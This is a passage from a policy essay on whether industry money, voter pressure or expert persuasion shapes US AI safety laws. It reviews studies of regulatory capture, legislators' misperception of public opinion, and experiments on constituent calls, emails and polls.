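The evidence on rulemaking is mixed, though. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, and later ones found that it did. The paper also examines 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US agencies on 40 AI matters. After adjusting for comment length, it finds that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. This counts against the idea that companies win by giving agencies more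 research, although companies that can speak to officials directly may not need to put evidence in their comments. The paper also cites research showing that mass-comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

### Deterrence

Alex Bores thought the companies opposing him wanted to frighten other legislators too, and such a threat is most effective when the companies don't have to carry it out.

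Suppose that backing an AI safety bill would raise a legislator's chance of re-election by one percentage point, and that a super PAC's campaign against them would lower it by 20 points. A 5 per cent chance of being targeted would then cancel the benefit. A super PAC with money for ten campaigns could create that risk for 200 legislators if they didn't know which ten it would target, and it would spend nothing if none of them backed the bill.

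In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, the announcement influenced these officials before they had seen the effects of the firm's spending.

Preemption can deter legislators in a similar way, since few want to spend a year on a law that Congress might override. A political consultant told Obsolete that the moratorium's supporters originally hoped to make state lawmakers wonder whether their laws would hold up. That prospect didn't deter New York's legislature, which passed the RAISE Act while the moratorium was still before Congress.

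Nobody can count the bills that legislators decided against, so anyone who wants to believe in the industry's power can attribute every missing bill to fear. Better evidence comes from legislators who explain why they gave up, as Utah's Doug Fiefia did. But Fiefia then won, and the industry's threats become less frightening each time a legislator they target wins.

### Do average citizens have any influence?

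The best-known evidence for this view is Gilens and Page's study of 1,779 proposed changes to US policy. For each proposal, they compared what the government did with the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and organised interest groups. The affluent group, people at the 90th percentile of income, represented economic elites.

Earlier research had found that policy agreed with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. Gilens and Page argued that most of this agreement was a coincidence, because affluent people often want the same things as everyone else. When they included all of the groups in one statistical model, affluent people and business groups had substantial influence on policy, while average citizens and mass-membership interest groups had almost none. Gilens and Page had measured citizens' preferences more directly than the other variables, so they thought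 flaws in the data should have made citizens look more influential (passage reproduced in Econlib, 2014).

Other political scientists soon disputed the result. Bashir (2015) argued that the test was prone to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. When two groups usually agree, a statistical model has few cases it can use to separate their effects. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often, 53 per cent of the time against 47 per cent for the middle class.

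Peter Enns argued in 2015 that affluent and middle-income people tend to rank policies in much the same order, even when affluent people support a particular policy more strongly. A government that followed only the middle class would therefore produce policies similar to those we see.

These replies seriously weaken the claim that average citizens don't matter. They do less to weaken the finding about business groups, because they mostly compare rich people with people on middle incomes. That comparison isn't very relevant to AI safety laws, because it leaves out companies such as OpenAI, and people at the 90th income percentile may want AI regulated as much as people on middle incomes do.

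The study also can't be used to judge how much public attention matters, because it covers only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. That leaves out the obscure amendments where business ought to be strongest. The data run from 1981 to 2002, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government’s Policies*, so they end before super PACs existed. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, quoted in The Daily Princetonian's *Study reveals that average citizens wield minimal political power* (2014), praised the work but found it puzzling that the problem hadn't grown worse as economic inequality increased. That is hard to explain if influence simply follows money.

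Gilens and Page also warn that a business group's high success rate doesn't prove that it has influence, because the group may take public positions mainly on issues where it expects to win. This warning applies to AI bills too.

### Studies of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American researchers, think-tank staff and campaigners. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information about their own systems. Only four named donations and gifts as important at the time.

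These numbers measure what experts believed, not how much influence companies had. The researchers didn't contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI, and the interviews took place before any state had passed a frontier AI safety law. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured in this sense, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

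Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and found 249. The results depended heavily on how they chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles drawn from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 they found through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Applying the categories also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same labels for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. The researchers say they were not trying to measure how much capture occurs, and their list of categories is more useful as a guide to what to look for.

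Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that senators repeated three ideas that industry witnesses favoured: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies need freedom to innovate so that American values prevail over China's. In her best example, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but said that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

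Some of Leach's other examples don't show senators learning from industry. She quotes an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. She also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her own appendix lists only eight of the 21 witnesses as wholly in that category. Another five had past or partial ties to the industry, and some of those five were critics.

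Agreeing with industry about the future of AI doesn't necessarily make a senator oppose regulation, either. Blumenthal said at the second hearing that he didn't think a pause in AI development would happen. Less than two months later, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced models, a stricter rule than any in the three state laws. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

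## The view that mass pressure is a poor guide to AI safety law

People who hold this view doubt that voters' demands would make good law, whereas the other two views are about whether voters or companies win. Industry groups think popular AI bills do economic harm that most voters don't see. Some people who want strict AI safety laws fear that a mass campaign would turn AI into a party issue, or would end up demanding something other than safer models.

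### Fifty sets of rules

Industry groups often complain about a "patchwork" of state laws, a word that Leading the Future's heads used at its launch (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The American Innovators Network makes the argument on behalf of small companies. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the costs of state AI laws fall hardest on startups, because larger firms can more easily absorb them. If so, voters who support a state law to restrain the biggest companies may be protecting those companies from competition.

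The argument is strongest where laws conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gives the example of online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company can't resolve this conflict by following the stricter rule.

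The argument fits frontier AI safety laws less well. A developer can meet all three states' incident-reporting deadlines by following the shortest one, and the heaviest duties fall only on the largest companies. SB 53 covers a handful of companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The American Innovators Network's petition *Stop the RAISE Act* nonetheless warned that early-stage startups might have to close. After Governor Hochul signed the act with amendments, the network said it shared the act's intent and appreciated her changes for small developers, though it still objected to the patchwork (American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*).

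Small firms have more reason to worry about broader laws, such as Colorado's original act on hiring and lending. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65 per cent of small businesses are concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. But the Chamber is a lobby group, and its figure measures how many firms are worried, not how much they have spent.

Opponents of preemption also object to the comparison. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues that Congress has passed almost no lasting AI law, so in practice the alternative to a patchwork of state laws is almost no AI law. This argument is weaker against a federal bill that sets its own rules.

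### The $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), which CCIA published six months earlier, estimated the saving at up to $269 billion over a decade.

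| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain when workers use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption because of preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra federal tax | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| **Total** | **$269 billion** | **$600 billion** |

To estimate the saving on contracts, Wagener multiplies the 15 per cent productivity gain by the 20 per cent rise in adoption to get 3 per cent, and applies that to $1.3 trillion of spending on professional services. This assumes both the 20 per cent rise and that contractors would pass the whole saving on to the government.

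The tax figure has a much bigger problem. Wagener takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, and credits the entire gain to preemption. This would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP while state laws remained in force. If preemption instead increased AI's contribution by 20 per cent, matching his assumption about adoption, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. That total would still leave out the value of any harm the state laws prevent.

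Wagener calls the estimate conservative because he chose the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect. But a low forecast doesn't make the estimate conservative if most of that effect would happen anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. According to CFO Dive, CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

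### What lobbyists know

Industry's argument about expertise is stronger. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said at the panel Keith covered that public support for mandatory AI audits appeared strong, but his colleagues still had to work out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers added that lawmakers first need to decide what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from established standards bodies. Legislators could receive thousands of letters demanding audits without learning how to solve either problem.

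Companies offer legislators technical advice. Google, Microsoft and Amazon gave formal feedback on AI bills in Connecticut and Texas, Pluribus News reports. But a company can be right about a drafting error and still propose the correction that suits it best. Legislators can also get technical advice elsewhere.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Industry's supporters say the other side's pressure isn't spontaneous either. In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, Lonsdale, an investor who backs Leading the Future, blames a "network of crony NGOs" for state AI bills.

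Much of the factual case for this view is correct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Safety groups are now also paying to reach the public. ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Anthropic was the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

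The industry uses the same tactics. Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy arm, can keep its donors secret (Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). The American Innovators Network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025, one of which included plans for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media (Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). In the sponsor's remarks at a later event, a network adviser complained that startups felt cut out of AI policymaking (Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech*, 2026).

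We can tell from the funding behind a message who could afford to reach people, but not whether those people mean what they say. Someone who writes to a senator after seeing a sponsored video about AI is still a constituent, but the senator has reason to discount the letter if its writer wouldn't hold the same opinion a month later or after hearing the other side.

### The charge against Anthropic

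David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture," meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. In August 2026 he wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, citing exemptions based on revenue and on spending to train models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

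This is a good answer as far as startups are concerned. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei made the first statement, so SB 53 applies to Anthropic but not to startups. The threshold doesn't show that the law is as much of a burden on Anthropic as on its large rivals, and a company that already publishes safety plans would have less to change. Some critics quoted by Brookings also fear that companies will stay just below the thresholds to avoid the duties.

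Sacks also objects that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval. A revenue exemption wouldn't shorten the wait for the companies in the queue. But none of the three state laws makes developers wait for approval, so the objection applies to a licensing system like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. Kahn replies that regulated industries can still be competitive, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The restaurant example may be weak evidence about an industry with a handful of frontier developers.

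### The case for persuading experts and officials

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues from inside the safety field against organising voters into a constituency for AI safety, much as supporters of public pressure recommend doing. He argues that funders would have to build such a movement, and that opponents could then dismiss the support that already exists as astroturfed. He also expects that simple slogans would come to dominate the movement and commit it to unworkable proposals.

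Members of a broad coalition might not want the same law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, residents protesting against a data center and researchers worried about the singularity. Angry voters could easily get a limit on data centers and no rules for frontier models, because a legislator who votes for the limit can claim to have acted on AI.

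Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* counters that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the panel Keith covered that voters increasingly connect AI, surveillance and data centers. If he is right, a campaign that starts with one of these issues may gain support for rules on the others.

Even people who want a broad movement worry about partisanship. One warns in *The current AI strategic landscape* that "if this becomes a left v right issue we're in a lot of trouble".

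### How AI began to divide the parties

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how this happens in state legislatures. They emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2 per cent. They also traced the hearings and votes behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

The parties agreed more about the problem than about what to do. Of the legislators surveyed, 65 per cent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 per cent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

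Jacobson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the laws. An Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial won unanimous support after its sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept the demand for transparency. In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI reviewed their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed making employers report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers passed on a party-line vote, but the state's limits on facial recognition won Republican votes the following year, after six academics supported them.

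Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can cause a party split: how supporters define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who speaks for the bill, and which existing policy area the bill becomes attached to. This gives some support to Leicht's side, because catastrophic risk is a new problem that neither party owns, and both parties ranked academics second among the people worth hearing on AI's ethical and social effects.

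The study doesn't show that mass campaigns cause polarisation, though, because it didn't test them. The parties also divided as the policy tools became tougher, so mandatory audits might split them even without a mass campaign. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped to draft the Idaho law, and experts weren't the main force behind it.

The survey included only about 43 Democrats and took place before ChatGPT or any frontier AI safety law existed. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that passed, so they couldn't tell how many others had failed because of partisanship.

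### The case for more advocates

Other people in the field think it has plenty of experts but too few people telling legislators what the experts have found. In 2025, one advocate counted about 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 56 full-time advocates. On this view, research changes policy only when somebody takes it to a decision-maker, so an extra researcher adds little when few people do that, and the field should reverse the ratio.

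The count relied on job titles and quick judgements about public biographies, and the person who made it ran an advocacy group that was short of money. A ratio also doesn't measure how much another advocate would achieve. More importantly, the advocates counted had jobs such as government relations and communications. Hiring more of them could mean more expert persuasion in private meetings, and needn't involve the public.

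ControlAI's British campaign is better evidence that advocates can talk about catastrophe without dividing the parties. By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians from across the political spectrum had backed its statement, although staffers and members had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But ControlAI won much of this support by briefing members in person, as supporters of expert persuasion recommend. Britain's parties may also be easier to unite on AI than America's.

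### What evidence would settle these arguments

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe, or whether a voter's electricity bill should matter less than an expert's fear of extinction. Data can't settle these questions, but most of the other claims are empirical.

| Claim | Evidence that would help decide it |
|---|---|
| State AI laws burden small firms | Small firms' compliance costs before and after a law takes effect, compared with similar firms elsewhere |
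| Preemption would speed up AI adoption | Adoption rates in similar states with and without AI laws |
| Anthropic backs rules that handicap its rivals | Each developer's compliance costs as a share of revenue, and whether Anthropic supports rules that cost it more than others |
| Campaigns create support that isn't real | Surveys of people who signed petitions, some months later and after they have heard opposing arguments |
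| Mass campaigns make AI a party issue | The gap between the parties before and after a campaign, in places that had one and places that didn't |
| Experts persuade legislators better than constituents do | An experiment that randomly gives legislators an expert briefing, letters from constituents, both or neither, and then tracks their votes |

Researchers have already run part of the last test, by sending state legislators expert information about AI.

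## Whether legislators know what constituents want, and respond when told

All three views assume that legislators have some idea of what their voters want. Researchers have often found that idea to be badly wrong. Constituents who call or write may therefore tell legislators something new, and a few experiments suggest that this can change votes. But the experiments are small, and hardly any concern AI.

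### How badly politicians misjudge their districts

Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, surveyed candidates for US state legislatures, including incumbents, in October 2014. About 1,800 replied, roughly a fifth of those invited. Respondents estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements on subjects such as guns and immigration. Broockman and Skovron compared these estimates with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used nearly the same wording.

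| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Abortion always available by choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Police may question suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% |

Politicians thought voters were about evenly split on background checks, but more than four in five voters supported them. The gaps between perceived and actual support have standard errors of only about one percentage point, so chance variation in sampling can't explain them.

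On every policy, politicians thought their voters were more conservative than the voters were. Both parties made this mistake, Republicans much more than Democrats. Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, so they had a fair idea of how their district compared with others, but they misjudged what most people in it wanted. Candidates in very competitive districts had the best reason to find out, but their estimates were no more accurate.

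Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudged their constituents' views because of who contacted them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member to express an opinion. Republicans were also especially likely to contact politicians from their own party. This is only a correlation, and Broockman and Skovron acknowledge that the error could shrink or reverse if liberals contacted politicians more, for instance to protest against President Trump.

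Legislators overestimated their constituents' conservatism on guns, but the survey didn't ask about AI, so we shouldn't assume that they also underestimate support for AI rules. Later research on elites who don't hold elected office found less of a conservative bias. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, one of the researchers describes a "false consensus effect", in which these elites believe the public agrees with them. If legislators do the same, those who aren't worried about AI will tend to think their voters aren't worried either.

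### What congressional staff think voters want

Members of Congress depend on senior staff for advice about their districts, and the staff make similar mistakes. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. They got 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 per cent. Over 80 per cent of respondents said constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to their advice.

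Of the congressional staffers surveyed, 91 per cent underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Staffers who had worked in Congress longer were no more accurate.

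Staff in close races weren't generally more accurate about what constituents wanted. Those who expected their boss to win by only two percentage points still misjudged constituents' opinion on background checks by about 43 points. This is a problem for the view that legislators follow opinion because they fear losing votes. They may well fear it, but that doesn't help them follow opinion much if they are wrong about what voters want.

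The errors were larger among staff who relied more on business and conservative groups, such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Rifle Association, than on unions and environmental groups. They were also larger in offices that got a greater share of their campaign money from the industries affected by each policy. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues think contact with these groups may distort what staff believe about voters.

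The survey data can't establish that contact with business groups leads staffers to assume voters are conservative. A conservative staffer might prefer to hear from the Chamber of Commerce and also assume that voters are conservative, without either one causing the other. Most of the business groups in the survey also took conservative positions, so the influence of business can't be separated from that of ideology. The effect is also hard to predict for AI, since the industry funds both sides.

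The researchers also ran a list experiment, which lets people admit to something awkward indirectly. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". Everyone reported only how many items applied. The average was 2.84 for the shorter list and 3.30 for the longer one, which implies that about 45 per cent of staff had gained a new perspective from a donor. With so few respondents, the margin of error runs from none of the staff to almost all of them, and those who gained a new perspective did not necessarily change sides.

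### Calls, emails and polls

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 18 of the staff and found that congressional offices generally log every call, email and letter in a database, along with the position it takes. Staff often include these tallies when they recommend how to vote. This suggests that messages could influence votes, but it doesn't show how much, because legislators who get many messages in favour of a bill may have planned to support it anyway.

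Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators hear from constituents. Daniel Bergan ran two with groups that were already campaigning. In the earlier experiment, published in 2009, New Hampshire legislators got emails supporting a bill to restrict smoking. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that an average of about three emails raised support for the bill by a statistically significant 20 percentage points.

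The small size of the districts makes this result less surprising. The review estimates that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails amount to one for every thousand constituents. The same proportion in a US House district of about 760,000 people would be 760 emails. Members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so 760 emails might look like a few days of ordinary mail.

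The later experiment, *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2015), tested phone calls about a Michigan bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called voters, told them about a boy who had killed himself after an assault, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes. It connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to get no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Legislators in the groups that got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

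Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that getting 65 calls rather than 22 made no detectable difference to legislators. He suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from extra calls, but it gives campaigners some reason to spread their callers across many legislators.

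The Michigan calls also complicate the complaint that paid campaigns create fake support. The callers were real voters who agreed to speak, but most presumably wouldn't have called if a firm hadn't phoned them first and offered to connect them. Legislators responded anyway, perhaps because they didn't know how the calls came about or didn't care.

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether legislators would respond to poll results without any calls from constituents. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Their 2011 paper reported that these legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted than those who hadn't seen the results.

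New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so the estimate is uncertain. Those who got the results may also have discussed them with colleagues who didn't, which would make the two groups vote more alike and hide some of the effect. In a 2014 reanalysis, Alexander Coppock accounted for such conversations and estimated that the total effect was nearly twice as large. He withdrew that result in *Information Spillovers* (2016) because of a coding error, and concluded that the experiment was too small to detect these effects.

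Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter got a much more discouraging result with polls in 2021. In two experiments, they invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard showing opinion in their districts. Only about 11 per cent opened it, despite repeated reminders, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards about what their constituents thought.

| Experiment | What legislators got | Outcome measured | Result |
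|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire (2009) | About 3 emails | Vote on a smoking bill | 20 points more support |
| New Mexico (2011) | A poll of their own district | Vote on spending | Much closer to district opinion |
| Michigan (2015) | 22 to 65 phone calls | Vote on an anti-bullying bill | About 12 points more support |
| Kalla and Porter (2021) | An invitation to a dashboard of polls | Accuracy about voters' opinions | No improvement |

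### Why the results differ

A ringing phone is harder to ignore than a link, which is part of the answer. If only 11 per cent of legislators open a dashboard, even a 20-point effect on each of them would move the average across all legislators by only about two points. But the low rate of opening doesn't explain why those who opened it learned so little.

The issues each study covered may explain more of the difference in results. Kalla and Porter's dashboard covered prominent national issues, on which legislators have firm beliefs about their voters. Butler and Nickerson's poll covered specific proposals in a special session, on which a legislator probably had little idea what the district thought. The Michigan bill was similar in that, as Bergan notes, the press hadn't covered it much and the parties hadn't taken clear positions. He expects calls to have less effect on more publicised and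 polarising issues.

A call also shows that somebody cared enough to speak up and may notice the vote, while a poll shows only which side voters take. In the earlier model of votes at stake, a call raises the legislator's estimate of s, the share of voters who notice. This can't fully explain why legislators respond to constituents' views, though, because the New Mexico legislators got only a poll and seem to have responded to it.

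Chance probably accounts for some of the difference too. Suppose we split Michigan's 148 legislators into two equal groups and 80 per cent of them would vote yes whatever we did. Luck alone would produce a gap of 13 points or more about one time in twenty. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for party and past votes, as Bergan and Cole did, but a small experiment is still likely to miss small effects. When it finds a significant effect, the estimate is likely to be too high. I expect calls to help, but by less than 12 to 20 points.

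The Michigan result may not carry over to AI safety laws. The campaigners did little besides the calls to promote their bill, and although at least one conservative Christian group opposed it, they faced nothing like the AI industry's spending. An AI bill may resemble the anti-bullying bill while it is in a state committee and few people have heard of it. Once super PACs are advertising about it, a few dozen calls may make little difference.

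*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how many messages it would take to change the outcome of a vote, after shrinking the experimental effects to be cautious. The median estimate is 17,000 for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for Congress. ControlAI says it has helped send 195,000 messages to US officials. If all of them had been about one bill in Congress, they would have had about a 9 per cent chance of changing the result by the model's estimate, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 24 per cent. That range may be too narrow, because the Congress figure is extrapolated from two states with one bill each.

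The evidence above does not show whether campaigners would do better to hire lobbyists. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with professional lobbyists, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions.

### Whose letters count

Legislators' staff are more likely to think letters represent constituents' opinions when the writers work for a large local company. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked the staff they surveyed to imagine that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill, and randomly varied who had sent them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 per cent of staff thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 per cent when the writers were described only as constituents, and 29 per cent when they belonged to a nonprofit citizens' group.

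These percentages are rough because each version went to between 17 and 36 staff and the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance. But the gap between employees and members of citizens' groups is large enough to take seriously. Over a third of the staff who read about letters from citizens' groups said the letters were "not at all representative". Most people who write to Congress about AI safety will probably do so through such a group. A company that gets its engineers to write may persuade staff that the whole district shares the engineers' view, even though the engineers have more at stake in the bill than almost anybody else.

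Sending more letters may not fix this. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the volume of messages had no effect on responsiveness for prominent issues and a negative effect for obscure ones. The proposed explanation is that extra emails are now so easy to generate that their number is weak evidence of what voters want, so legislators rely on whether they trust the source. The negative effect for obscure issues seems to conflict with the Michigan experiment. But legislators' descriptions of how they react to mass mail may differ from how they vote, and the Michigan calls came from people the legislator's office could talk to.

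### Emails about AI, and emails written by AI

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one of the few experiments on persuading legislators about AI. In 2021, they worked with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails told a story about a person affected by AI, some gave expert information, and others only introduced the organisation. The Schiffs tracked whether legislators clicked links to further material or signed up for a webinar.

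Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, and both did better than the plain introduction. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners who think ordinary people can speak to legislators about a technical subject. But every email came from the same think tank, so the result doesn't settle whether experts or constituents are more persuasive. Clicking a link also doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill.

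Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell constituents' emails from machine-written ones. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on six issues, including guns, schools and health care. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. GPT-3 was much worse at writing than current models, so the gap has probably narrowed.

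A reply doesn't prove that a legislator believed a letter or gave it any weight, and some offices reply automatically. Still, the result is bad news for anyone who relies on mass mail. Bergan thinks contact from constituents is potentially powerful because it shows how committed they are to an issue. When a letter took a voter half an hour to write, 200 different letters meant that 200 people had each given up some time, but one person can now produce that many in a few minutes.

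Suppose 40 constituents write to a legislator about an AI bill, and somebody else sends 160 generated letters under invented names. If staff can't tell which are which, the best they can do is treat each letter as having a one-in-five chance of being real. The 40 constituents then carry only as much weight as eight would have before. Whoever sent the fakes might not care whether the office believed them, as long as it stopped trusting its mail. Companies have already used fake public comments in the fight over US internet rules.

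This probably makes phone calls, meetings and letters from verifiable addresses more valuable, at least until AI voices make phone calls hard to trust too. It also helps people the office already knows, such as local employers and professional lobbyists. AI safety campaigners have particular reason to avoid AI-polished letters, since opponents who found out could easily use them to discredit the campaign.

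### Signatures without a bill in Britain

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's British campaign statement, which calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Ninety-three of them sat in the Westminster parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

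These figures come from lgonza and a co-author's evaluation of the campaign, published on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which was founded by some ControlAI staff and collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators disclose all this and invite criticism, but they also conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding, so their evidence warrants a little more scrutiny than usual.

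They say the campaign took sixteen months, starting in December 2024, and had about three staff working on the British parliament. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024. Counted from then, the campaign would have taken about twenty months and averaged just over six signatures a month instead of nearly eight.

About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met ControlAI and hadn't already supported its campaign went on to sign its statement, which is impressive given that the statement mentions extinction. But politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so we can't conclude that ControlAI would persuade half of those who haven't agreed to meet. We also don't know how many would have signed if ControlAI had sent them the statement without a briefing. Some politicians did sign without one. ControlAI had held a little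 over 160 meetings, and 48.5 per cent of 160 is about 78, so a fair number of the 125 signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting started.

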